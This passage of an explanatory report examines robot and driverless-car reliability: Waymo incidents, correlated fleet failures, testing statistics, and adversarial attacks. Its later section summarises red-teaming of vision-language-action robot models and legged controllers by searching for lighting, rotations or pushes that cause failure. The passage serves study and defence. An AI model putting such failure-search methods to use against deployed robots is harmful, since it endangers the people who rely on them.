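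These results are Waymo's and may not apply to driverless cars in general. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco until October 2023, when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, found a higher crash rate for Cruise than for Waymo in the same city, although Waymo had driven only about a million miles there and Cruise about three quarters of a million. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a rate for Cruise because only Waymo published adequate mileage data, but they judged 35 per cent of Cruise's reported crashes serious enough for a police report, against 18 per cent of Waymo's.

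### Failures without a crash

A driverless car can drive badly for a long time without hitting anything. Waymo's freeway service is the clearest example, and none of the independent crash rates cover it. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area on 18 May 2026. Elliot Slade, who rode in a Waymo that month, told CBS News that the car sped up at a construction site with police nearby (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

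Waymo stopped its freeway rides and in June recalled its whole fleet of nearly 3,900 cars to change the software. Its filing described more than a dozen entries into closed work zones. The company said the software could fail to recognise the zone or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second cause is awkward for engineers because swerving into an empty-looking lane to avoid traffic may be a sensible trade-off on an ordinary road, but a coned-off lane may contain workers.

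Freeway rides resumed in July, starting in Phoenix. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and officers had to block it with their vehicles. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo also suspended freeway rides elsewhere. The company pointed out that the Route 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions. They would therefore not count toward its crash rate.

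US drivers must stop for a school bus when it flashes red lights and extends its stop arm, so a car that was free to pass a bus may have to stop for it a few seconds later. Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past buses that had stopped for children, and in December 2025 the company recalled about 3,000 cars to correct the software. By then, the Austin school district had counted 19 violations, at least five of them after an earlier update. As with the freeway closures, the first fix did not cover enough of the situations the cars later encountered.

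Floods are difficult for another reason, since water can look like a flat road and hide its depth. In May 2026, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. It also recalled more than 3,000 cars over a software fault that let some of them drive into standing water. Pausing service narrows the operational design domain, which protects passengers immediately but doesn't make the cars better at judging water.

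The San Diego incident of November 2026 is harder to assess. A driverless Waymo stopped across the trolley tracks at the County Center/Little Italy station, and the crossing gates came down around it. As the train approached, the car reversed through a gate and broke it. Nobody was hurt. Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*, citing a local television station, reports a station guard's account that two passengers had already got out. Once the car was on the tracks, breaking the gate was probably the right choice, and a system designed never to drive through a barrier would have done worse. The car's error was stopping on the tracks, and the transit agency was still investigating why it did so when KPBS published *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026). By then, Waymo had not answered questions about the stop, and no specific correction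 had been announced.

### Why one event can stop many cars

In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked streets. Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the company to remove its cars during the outage, according to a news item listed in Streetsblog San Francisco's *Headlines, December 23* (2025).

A driver who reaches a dead traffic light should treat the junction as a four-way stop. Waymo's software contained this rule, and the company reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dead signals on the day of the power cut. But the cars sometimes asked a remote assistant for confirmation before crossing. The power cut produced so many requests at once that the answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo promised to send its cars information about outages so that they could proceed with fewer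 checks.

If a thousand cars each send a one-minute request at the same time, Waymo's roughly 70 assistants need about 14 minutes to answer them all. By then, the first cars will have reached another dead traffic light and may have sent a second request. A service with plenty of spare staff on an ordinary afternoon can therefore fall behind within minutes.

Besides remote assistance, the cars share software and maps, so a situation that confuses one car is likely to confuse the next. Suppose each of 1,000 cars gets stuck on one day in a thousand. If the causes are independent, about one car gets stuck on a typical day, and even seven on the same day would be very rare. If the cause is always something that affects the whole city, all 1,000 get stuck together about once every 1,000 days. The average is one stuck car a day in both cases, but a tow truck can deal with one car, while 1,000 stuck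 at once can close the streets.

Human drivers differ in eyesight, patience and knowledge of the back streets, and they do not all wait for answers from one office. At a dead traffic light, some hesitate, others wave each other through, and a few turn round. Their failures are not fully independent, since a power cut also causes jams among human drivers. In April 2024, human drivers too followed a Waymo into a closed road beside a freeway ramp. The first Waymo had pulled over in an area marked off by cones, and five more ended up there, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024). The first car's only other way out was the freeway, which the company did not then let its cars use without a human driver. This safety limit left the car with no legal route, and roadside staff needed up to half an hour to clear the lanes.

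Large public events can create the same conditions without any breakdown. Waymo's cars also disrupted traffic around San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks, when crowds and road closures affect many streets at once. Less is publicly known about what went wrong in the software that night, but the cars are busiest where the crowd is, so many of them encounter the same closures together.

One advantage of shared software is that engineers can install a good correction in every car, whereas each human driver has to learn the lesson separately. The return of the freeway incidents in November shows the limits of this advantage. A correction that works for the closures in a test set can still fail at the next closure, and then it fails across the whole fleet.

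These stoppages are more serious in emergencies, because fire engines and ambulances need the same roads. Hatlestad reports that Lurie, formerly a supporter of Waymo, warned the state that emergency crews could face a wall of stalled cars. California's April 2026 rules address part of the problem. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and that officials can send an electronic order for a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. Such an order should help with cars that are still moving, but much less with a car that is boxed in at a junction where the traffic lights are out, or one that has lost its data connection in the same power cut.

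The public cannot tell how common such stoppages are. California requires Waymo to report them to the state's utilities commission, but the company has redacted where its cars stop away from the kerb and for how long. Without those records, outsiders cannot calculate hours of blocked road per million miles or check whether that rate is falling along with the crash rate.

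## Why does variety cause failures, and how much testing would prove reliability?

Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week on ordinary streets and have still entered coned-off lanes. Helix 2.5 can fold a towel in one house and fail in the next. Failures like these happen because learned models rely on cues that held only in training, small mistakes lead a robot into situations its training didn't cover, and ordinary conditions combine in more ways than anyone can test.

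### Cues that held only in training

A model that learns by imitation uses whatever in its input helps predict the recorded movements, even if it is irrelevant to the task. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Suppose the camera stood on the left in every recording of a robot loading a dishwasher, and on the right in every recording of it wiping a table. A model that ignored the instruction and chose the task from the camera angle would do as well in training as one that followed the instruction, but it would fail when somebody moved the camera.

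Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, deliberately produced almost exactly this failure. They fine-tuned π0 on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave it the second instruction from viewpoint A, the robot carried out the first. In a simulator, they also told three other models to put a spoon on a towel, and all three consistently went to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the training data.

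Those three models had learned from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million robot episodes from many laboratories, so a plain shortage of data is not an obvious explanation. Xing and colleagues blame the way the pool is put together. Each laboratory's recordings vary little, and different laboratories' recordings hardly overlap, so the look of the room gives away which tasks are likely. For two collections that share no tasks and no camera angles, they show that the strength of this link is

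4 / (C + 4)

on a scale from 0 (the angle reveals nothing about the task) to 1 (it reveals everything). C is the total variety, in bits, of the tasks and the angles within the two collections. If each collection has one task and one angle, C is 0 and the link is perfect. If each has 16 equally common tasks and 16 equally common angles, C is 16 and the link falls to 0.2. Overlap between the collections weakens it further. Filming the same chores from many angles should therefore help more than adding another laboratory with one fixed camera.

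Better training methods can also reduce the problem. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict a compressed description of the coming scene that leaves out incidental visual details. Their method had an average success rate of 69.1 per cent on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated test of robustness to visual changes. This was 11.4 percentage points higher than the best alternative, but about three in ten attempts still failed.

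Changed conditions hurt performance on some tasks far more than on others. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a simulated benchmark of 44 tasks that compared four robot models. The best, the company's own, succeeded 53.9 per cent of the time in surroundings like those in training and 34.3 per cent in changed ones. Its success rate fell only from 97.5 to 87.5 per cent for putting fruit in a basket, but from 90 per cent to zero for putting a cup on a plate and from 90 to 2.5 per cent for opening a door. A robot may therefore do one chore well in a new room but be useless there at another that it had learned about equally well.

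### Small errors and long tasks

A robot's own mistakes also change what it sees next. If the gripper stops a centimetre too far left, the camera shows a view slightly different from any in the recordings it learned from. The next movement is then likely to be a little worse and to lead to an even less familiar view. Skilled demonstrators seldom make such mistakes, so their recordings contain few examples of recovering from them.

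Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell calculated how much one error can lead to others in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose a model errs on 1 per cent of steps while it stays in familiar situations. If errors didn't affect later steps, a 20-step task would contain 0.2 wrong steps on average. If the first error instead made every later step wrong, the average would be about 2. In this worst case, the average number of wrong steps grows roughly with the square of the task's length, as long as errors remain rare.

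Even without this effect, long tasks are hard, because the success rates of independent steps multiply:

- 20 steps at 99 per cent each: 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent
- 20 steps at 95 per cent each: 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent

Retries greatly improve these success rates. If a robot that completes 95 per cent of steps on the first try notices every failure and gets one more independent attempt, each step succeeds 99.75 per cent of the time and the whole task about 95 per cent of the time. But some failures, such as breaking the glass or knocking the mug behind the stove, cannot be undone. If one failure in five is of this kind, the whole task succeeds about 79 per cent of the time.

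X Square Robot ran a model in simulation that had been trained only on real recordings, and found that retrying worked for one task but not for another. When the robot had to put a spoon in a bowl, it tried about ten times before picking up the spoon, but still completed 80 per cent of its runs. It also kept trying to put a pair of glasses on a shelf, but a bad placement could fold the legs of the glasses, leaving them in a position the model had never encountered. It completed none of the simulated runs of that task, compared with 70 per cent on the real robot.

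The formula also fails when the steps are not independent. A retry is unlikely to help if low sun in the camera caused the first miss and the sun is still there. Shared causes can also make long tasks easier than the formula predicts. If a robot succeeds at everything in 19 kitchens out of 20 and at nothing in the twentieth, on average it completes 95 per cent of steps and also 95 per cent of 20-step tasks. Developers who report only a per-step average hide whether failures are spread across kitchens or concentrated in a few.

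Robots have the least room to recover from errors in precise work. X Square Robot trained π0.5 on 1,398 simulated demonstrations of stacking 12 blocks, and the model stacked 3.75 on average and never more than six. Naming each stage in the instructions raised the average to 4.4 and the best run to ten. A slightly off-centre block at the bottom of the tower does no harm by itself, but it leaves less margin for every block above it.

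### Ten conditions with five values each

Kitchens differ in lighting, counter height, flooring, clutter, type of mug and so on. If ten such factors can each take five values, there are 5^10, or 9,765,625, possible kitchens. A robot that spent one minute in each would need more than 18 years without a break.

Testers can avoid most of this if the factors act separately. Forty-one tests would then be enough, one for a standard kitchen and one for each of the 40 ways to change a single factor. The robot-arm trials at Minnesota suggested that object position, camera position and table height act roughly separately, because the loss from changing two of them together was about the sum of the losses from changing each alone. Testers who worry that two factors might interact can cover all 1,125 pairs of values in a few dozen well-chosen tests, since each test contains 45 pairs.

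However, some failures appear only when particular factors combine. For example, tests of a single Waymo car at a single dark junction could not have revealed the flood of requests for advice during the San Francisco power cut. The arithmetic also doesn't help with factors that nobody thought to list, and open environments usually have some.

### How much does a flawless record prove?

Nobody can test every case, so developers test a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. If a robot's true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate reasonably compatible with a clean record is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent. For large n, that value is very close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and say that after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below 3/n with 95 per cent confidence.

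Thirty flawless trials show only that the failure rate is probably below about 10 per cent. A robot that fails one time in ten would pass such a test about 4 per cent of the time. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent takes 300 flawless trials, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000. A single failure in n trials raises the limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a developer who sees one needs over 50 per cent more trials to support the same claim.

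Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The calculation used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, estimates a similar rate of 1.10 for 2025, which makes the requirement about 273 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. If that rate lasted, the requirement would rise to about 303 million miles, because driverless cars would have to match safer human drivers.

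Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes even longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars' true death rate were 20 per cent below the human rate, a study would need 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. For a 5 per cent improvement, it would need 215 billion. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so detecting a 20 per cent improvement takes only 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes. This is why the evidence about Waymo is much better for crashes and injuries than for deaths.

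They concluded that companies could not prove safety on the road before releasing the cars to the public. That still holds, but the companies released the cars anyway, and large fleets then covered the distance quickly. Waymo's cars now drive over four million miles a week, at which rate 273 million miles takes about 16 months. If the cars' true death rate were 80 per cent below the human rate, roughly half a billion miles would probably be enough to show that they are safer.

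The comparison would still be imprecise because the national rate includes country roads and motorcycles, whose riders die at about 20 times the average rate per mile, while Waymo drives mostly in cities. A low death rate on easier roads would not show that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on those roads.

Home robots have no comparable record. If a household would accept one serious injury per 100,000 hours of operation, a company would need about 300,000 hours without a serious injury to support the claim that its robot is that safe. Running continuously, a single robot would take 34 years to reach that total, and a hundred robots would take four months.

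### When the city, the software or the season changes

The rule of three assumes that future trials come from the same mix of conditions as past ones. An opponent who seeks out the rare failures breaks this assumption, and moving to a new city can break it too. Insurers face this problem when they must quote a premium for driverless cars in a city where none have yet driven.

Jang counted 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas between June 2025 and April 2026, and estimated about 116 million miles of driving.

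| Area | Crashes | Miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Weight on the area's own record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 |

These rates include every crash that Waymo had to report to the federal government, regardless of fault, so they are far higher than rates based on insurance claims or police reports. The rate in Austin was three and a half times that in Phoenix, although the same company ran both services. Part of that gap may come from the mileage estimates. Jang split the miles among the areas according to each area's share of Waymo's total since the service began, which probably underestimates the miles in Austin, where most of the driving was recent.

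The last column comes from credibility theory, which insurers use to combine a small local record with a larger general one. The weight ranges from 0, which uses only the average of all four areas, to 1, which uses only the area's own crashes. For Phoenix, the estimate is 0.455 × 2.90 + 0.545 × 5.59, or about 4.4 crashes per million miles. Even after 47 million miles there, more than half the weight stays on the overall average, because crash rates also varied between periods and software versions within each area.

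Forecasts for new cities were very uncertain. Jang measured how similar cities are in their roads, population and past crashes, and used the similarities to forecast rates for Denver, Boston and Miami before any local driving. The top of the 95 per cent range was about 19 times the bottom for Denver, 58 times for Boston and 250 times for Miami. When Jang predicted each of the four existing areas from the other three, the similarity measure did no better than treating the cities as interchangeable. His simulations suggest it would take about twelve cities to tell whether the measure helps, so for now a claim that a new city is "like Phoenix" is mostly a judgement.

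Software updates raise the same difficulty because each one changes the driver. A strict analyst would restart the mileage count after every update. If a company released a major update every three months, a fleet covering four million miles a week would log only about 52 million miles on each version, well short of 273 million. A lenient analyst would keep counting, reasoning that most updates change little and are meant as improvements. The public record doesn't show which approach is closer to the truth, because about 99 per cent of the crashes in Jang's data carry the same version label, and the data don't identify updates within that version.

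Seasonal changes are easier to deal with because they recur. A service that has run only from April to October has no evidence of how its robots perform in snow, however many miles they have driven, but it can collect some by running through the next winter.

### Will more data and larger models close the gap?

Language models improved predictably as companies enlarged them and trained them on more text, and developers of robot models expect the same approach to work again. They hope that enough robot recordings, combined with images, text and video from other sources, will produce a robot that can handle new places and new tasks. Their best evidence is that Helix 2.5 improved when trained on everyday videos of people, and π0.7 improved when trained on more varied data.

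How far this kind of progress will go depends on how quickly failures fall as data grows. Helix 2.5 failed 44 per cent of its trials. If every tenfold increase in data cut failures by a factor of ten, about 44 times as much data would bring them down to 1 per cent. If every tenfold increase only halved failures, reaching 1 per cent would take about 300,000 times as much. Figure's comparison has only two points, with the videos and without, which is too few to tell which rate is closer to the truth. Open X-Embodiment's million episodes suggest that the amount of data matters less than its variety.

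X Square Robot let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a model not specialised for robots, control simulated robots by looking at camera images and choosing where the grippers should go. In changed conditions, Astra succeeded 36 per cent of the time, slightly more than X Square Robot's own model, which had trained on demonstrations of these tasks. This supports the view that general ability carries over to robots. But Astra took over 30 seconds for each decision while the simulation was paused, and real surroundings would keep changing during that time.

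Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum company iRobot, disputes that robots can become dexterous this way. In his essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that people handle objects largely by touch, with about 17,000 touch receptors in each hand, and that someone with numbed fingertips fumbles even with a match. Videos of people don't record this sense of touch. He thinks speech and image recognition succeeded because engineers already knew how to capture sound and pictures well, and that there is no comparable tradition for touch.

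Measured results support a weaker version of Brooks's claim about touch. All four robot models that X Square Robot compared failed every attempt to plug in a charger or do a task with a screw. Yet π0.7 folds T-shirts using only camera images and joint positions, so soft objects that tolerate imprecision do not seem to require touch. Astra, also without touch sensing, got much further with the charger than the robot models did. The simulator complicates this evidence because some precise tasks were harder in it than in reality, as with the glasses, and because Astra could pause it. Brooks seems right that touch would help with tight fits and slippery objects, but his case is weaker if he means that robots cannot do most household chores with cameras alone.

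Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a broader argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They hold that people, societies and most natural environments are complex systems, whose elements and rules of interaction keep changing. They conclude that any sample of past behaviour misrepresents future behaviour, and that no amount of data can produce a mathematical model good enough for a machine to match human performance. If they are right, engineers can never collect every case in the long tail, because new ones keep appearing.

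City traffic is such a system, yet Waymo's cars crash much less often in it than human drivers do. A car can drive safely without an accurate model of everyone on the street, because keeping its distance and braking when it is unsure work in many situations that its engineers never foresaw. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that Waymo succeeds by narrowing the problem with maps, service areas and remote staff. The flooded streets and freeway closures also fit their prediction that new cases will keep appearing. But their argument implies only that some failures will remain, not whether they will happen once in a thousand trips or once in ten million, which matters a great deal to a passenger.

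It would be strong evidence against these arguments if a robot kept its failure rate low over thousands of trials in places its builders had neither mapped nor recorded. Helix 2.5 is still far from that, even on familiar chores.

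## Why is an opponent harder to handle than chance?

In most of the failures described so far, nobody was trying to make the robot fail. An opponent who is trying can make a system that works well useless within a day, as happened in a test for DARPA's Squad X programme, which was developing sensors to alert soldiers to approaching people. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, Marines spent six days walking in front of a sensor to train its detection software. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the sensor and touch it without setting it off, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him. WashU's *The AI battlefield* (2023) adds that the sensor stood in an exposed location.

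The software had learned what walking people look like, and a rolling person or a moving box looks different. This is distribution shift, but the Marines caused it on purpose. They could do this without seeing any code, by guessing what the six days of walking used for training had left out.

One day with eight people is weak evidence of how often such tricks work. The story comes from *Four Battlegrounds*, by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who heard it from the DARPA official Phil Root. Neither retelling gives the sensor's detection rate for people who walked up normally, so the sensor may simply have been poor. It was also probably several years old when the book appeared in 2023, since DARPA's *Squad X Improves Situational Awareness, Coordination for Dismounted Units* (2018) describes the programme's first field test. Scharre cautioned that the result did not indicate what AI could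 do by 2023.

### Average loss and worst loss

The difference between chance and an opponent has an exact form. Let ℓ(x) be the probability that a robot fails in situation x, and let P be the mix of situations that arises naturally. The risk from chance is an average over that mix:

R_average = E_{x∼P}[ ℓ(x) ]

An opponent chooses the situation. If A is the set of situations he can produce, the risk he can impose is the largest value in that set:

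R_worst = max_{x∈A} ℓ(x)

A rare failure hardly affects the average, but the second formula does not depend on how often a failure would occur by chance. If a robot fails in a situation that would arise naturally once in a billion times, an opponent who can find that situation and set it up can make the robot fail.

In *Eva-VLA*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of risk for several robot models in simulation. They rotated the objects, changed the lighting, or placed ordinary pictures such as barcodes on the table. For each kind of change, they first chose the settings at random, then used a search program that tried ten settings, moved towards those that did the most damage, and repeated this for 50 rounds. The program needed only the robot's observed behaviour. The table gives the failure rates of π0.5, which failed 4 per cent of the time when nothing was changed.

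| Change | Random settings | Worst settings found | Worst settings after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object rotation | 35% | 86% | 57% |
| Pictures on the table | 12% | 46% | 24% |
| Lighting | 5% | 12% | 6% |

An opponent who controls only the lamp is therefore much less dangerous to this model than one who can rotate the objects. The harmful rotations were also quite specific. On one set of tasks, the worst rotations caused 98 per cent failure, but when the researchers spread the settings ten times more widely around them, failures fell to 18 per cent, the same as for random rotations.

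Some of those rotations may have made the task impossible for that arm, whatever software controlled it. Zhao, Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) by keeping only scenes in which the robot succeeded at least once in four attempts. Their search moved objects, the camera and the light, and changed colours. The model π0.5 completed 98 per cent of the standard tasks but only 38 per cent of those in the scenes the search found.

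The gap can be even larger for walking robots. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) pushed a simulated four-legged robot in several standard ways, and it never fell in 1,000 trials. By the rule of three, a tester would conclude that such pushes topple it less than 0.3 per cent of the time. They then trained a neural network to choose the pushes under the same force limit, and these pushes toppled the robot every time.

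Random pushes are unlikely to form a damaging sequence. If toppling a robot took five pushes in a row, each in the right one of eight directions, random pushes would succeed about once in 32,768 attempts. A thousand random trials would probably miss the weakness, but a program that learns from near-falls can work towards the right sequence.

### One weakness, a whole fleet

An opponent may not need a clever search for inputs that fool the system. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the opponent can keep presenting ordinary inputs until the system gets one wrong.

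Suppose a company runs 1,000 delivery robots that each meet 100 situations a day. The software fails in 1 out of every 1,000 natural situations, and fails again whenever one of those situations recurs. Chance then causes about 100 failures a day, scattered across the fleet.

An opponent who tries natural situations one after another needs 1,000 attempts on average to find a failure, or about 17 hours at a minute each. He can then make the robot fail every time by recreating the situation, which is a thousand times the natural rate. The same recipe works on every robot with the same software. If he publishes it and people try it once a day on each robot, the fleet will have about 1,100 failures a day instead of 100, although its software hasn't changed. Even if the recipe worked only half the time, there would be 600.

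Improving the software makes an opponent's search for a failure longer. At a natural failure rate of one in a million, one person working without a break would need almost two years on average to find one. But a thousand people sharing the work could finish in a day, and a better search method could make the search much shorter. Gilmer and colleagues attacked a model that reads handwritten digits and had withstood many attempts to fool it with very small changes to the image. They drew a line across each digit at a random angle, leaving the digit legible. They typically needed six attempts to find a line that made the model misread the digit.

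Ian Goodfellow argues that the number of errors a model makes usually matters less for security than whether those errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared with other models. People have beaten Go programs far stronger than themselves by repeating a single trick.

### Each fix changes the next attack

When engineers find and fix a weakness, the opponent looks for another. Gilmer and colleagues stress that it matters who moves first. If attackers commit to a method before the defender builds a model, the defender can collect examples and train on them. If the defender goes first, attackers can design their method around the finished model. A company that sells a robot has gone first, although it can respond later with updates. In research on image models, defenders often underestimated attackers who adapted to the finished model. Later work found that 18 proposed defences were weaker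 than their inventors had reported.

Suppose a robot has ten weaknesses, each causing a tenth of its natural failures. Engineers who fix nine of them reduce natural failures by 90 per cent, but an opponent who finds the tenth still succeeds every time. The fixes make the search for a weakness about ten times longer, which may deter the opponent. However, the robot's record against attacks on the first nine weaknesses is no evidence of how it would handle an attack on the tenth.

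Shi and colleagues staged such a sequence with their walking robot. They first limited the attacking network to sideways pushes from one side and retrained the robot to withstand them. They then trained a new attacker that could push from both sides, and it toppled the robot again, mostly by pushing from the side that the retraining had not covered. The researchers had left this gap on purpose, so the experiment shows that a new attacker can exploit a gap left by a fix, but not how often real fixes leave such gaps.

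Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence on that. They retrained π0.5 on its own successes in the difficult scenes, which raised its success rate from 38 to 82 per cent on similar scenes held back from training. On scenes from a different search program, which looked for failures but not variety, the rate rose only from 55 to 58 per cent. Training on the second program's scenes carried over much better, raising success on the first program's scenes from 38 to 70 per cent. It is therefore hard to predict how far a fix will generalise, and testing it only against the old attack can make it look much better than it is.

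Shi and colleagues also attacked a stronger walking controller, which a team had used in DARPA's Subterranean Challenge. False tilt readings of up to three degrees, combined with malicious steering commands, made the real robot lose its balance. In simulation, attacks that used only pushes, only false readings or only commands all failed, but every combination of two succeeded. Testing each type of attack separately would therefore have missed the weakness.

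The researchers then retrained the controller, replacing random disturbances with learned attacks 5 per cent of the time. Newly trained attackers failed to topple the robot, even with tilt errors of up to five degrees, and the controller followed steering commands about as accurately as before. The result covers only the kinds and sizes of disturbance the researchers allowed, but within those limits it is evidence against the idea that new attacks will always defeat an improved defence.

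### When should a robot be unpredictable?

An opponent who can predict what a robot will do can exploit it even if it makes no errors. *Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling* (Agmon, Kaminka and Kraus, 2014) gives the example of four robots guarding a 100-metre fence that forms a closed loop. They move in the same direction at one metre per second, evenly spaced, so one passes each point every 25 seconds. No other patrol by these robots at this speed visits every point more often.

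A robot passes each point on the fence every 25 seconds, and an intruder needs 20 seconds to get through. If he arrives at a random moment, a robot will catch him 80 per cent of the time. If he waits for a robot to pass and starts immediately behind it, he always gets in, so the patrol's worst-case detection rate is zero.

The robots can improve the worst case by turning round at random moments, all together so that they stay evenly spaced. The intruder may know the probability of a turn, but he can't know when the next one will come. Game theorists model such problems as games in which the guard commits to a strategy and the intruder observes it before choosing his own. The guard's best strategy is often to choose at random, with carefully set probabilities. Agmon and colleagues calculate the turning probability that gives the highest chance of detection at the fence's weakest point.

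Random turns help only if the intruder needs between about 13 seconds and 25 seconds. If he needed 25 seconds or more, the fixed patrol would always catch him. If he needed less than about 13, there would always be a point that no robot could reach in time, whichever way the robots turned. Even between those limits, robots that turn back spend time on ground they have just checked, so they catch fewer of the intruders who arrive at random.

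An intruder can learn a patrol's habits without inside information. *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* (Ward, Bott and colleagues, 2025) simulates an intruder that starts with no knowledge of the patrol strategy and has between five minutes and an hour to make a single attempt. Using a neural network, the intruder records where the robots are, waits, and checks whether a break-in started at the time of the recording would have succeeded. This gives it hundreds of practice attempts without risk. It spends at least half the available time watching, then attacks when it predicts success. Ward and colleagues report that it outperformed existing intruder models. However, they assumed that it could see every robot at all times, which would be difficult in a real building.

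Randomising also works only if every option is acceptable. A patrol robot can turn left or right at random, but a driverless car must always brake for a pedestrian, so people can rely on it to yield. A random route would not have helped the Squad X sensor either, because it would have missed the cardboard box from any position.

### How decoys make a good detector unreliable

An opponent can also make a detector's correct answers less useful, by changing how often it meets the real thing. Suppose a drone searches for vehicles, and its detector flags 90 per cent of real vehicles and 80 per cent of decoys. Assume that nothing else sets it off. If there are k decoys for every real vehicle, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged object is real:

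P(real | flag) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8k)

Without decoys, every flag is correct. With one decoy per vehicle, the probability that a flag is correct is 0.9 / 1.7, or about 53 per cent. With four, it is 0.9 / 4.1, or about 22 per cent. The detector still finds 90 per cent of the real vehicles, as it did in testing, but almost four out of five flags are now false.

Some lookalikes occur by chance, and a developer can measure how common they are in a given place. An opponent who makes decoys, however, chooses how many to deploy per real vehicle, and can add more whenever decoys are cheaper than the response they provoke. With four decoys per vehicle, an operator who acts on every flag acts between four and five times for each real vehicle found, and on a battlefield each action may use up a missile.

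Even if the detector flagged every real vehicle, the probability that a flagged object is real would rise only from 22 to 24 per cent with four decoys. To make flags 90 per cent reliable, the detector would have to flag no more than 2.5 per cent of decoys, instead of 80 per cent. This might require a different sensor, such as one that measures engine heat, and the opponent could then try heating the decoys.

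### How dangerous are real opponents?

Real opponents have limited time, skill and money, so they may not find the best attack or be able to carry it out, as the worst case assumes. Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple their simpler walking robot in simulation with a joystick. The volunteers could push the robot and interfere with its steering, and each had five minutes after learning the controls. Only three succeeded. The attacking network could also practise against the robot's own controller in simulation, which an outsider might not be able to do. But a weakness that few people can find is still a problem if they can teach others to exploit it.

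Attackers also differ in how much access they have. Anyone who buys a home robot can experiment on it in private for months, whereas someone trying to get past a guarded sensor may have only one attempt. Gilmer and colleagues note that attackers usually choose the easiest method. A person who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes less expertise than computing a pattern that fools the camera. This is a reason to worry less about sophisticated attacks, but not about attacks in general.

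Goodfellow regards it as too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. If q is the share of encounters that involve an attack, the overall failure rate is

(1 − q) × natural failure rate + q × failure rate under attack

Whether a defence is worthwhile depends on how often the robot meets the situations it helps with. When Zhao and colleagues retrained π0.5, its performance fell by about 3 percentage points on the standard tasks and rose by about 44 on the difficult scenes. The retraining therefore improves overall performance if more than about 6 per cent of the situations the robot meets resemble those scenes. Gilmer and colleagues cite a similar threshold, 7.1 per cent, for one defence of an image classifier.

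The same formula lets us compare robots with people, who are also easy to deceive. Camouflage, disguises and mirrors fooled people long before cameras existed. Gilmer and colleagues note that people who have only a moment to look can even fall for images designed to mislead neural networks. A robot guard that somebody can trick may still be better than the human guard it replaces.

Suppose human guards miss 5 per cent of ordinary intruders and 20 per cent of those who use a certain trick. A robot misses only 1 per cent of ordinary intruders but all of those who use the trick. The robot misses fewer intruders overall if fewer than about 4.8 per cent of intruders use the trick.

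Human guards, like human drivers, don't all fail in the same way, so a trick that fools one may not fool the next. They can also become suspicious of something they have never seen before. Most would probably investigate if they heard laughter coming from a cardboard box, even with no training on boxes. Robots, however, have the advantage of not getting bored on a night shift.

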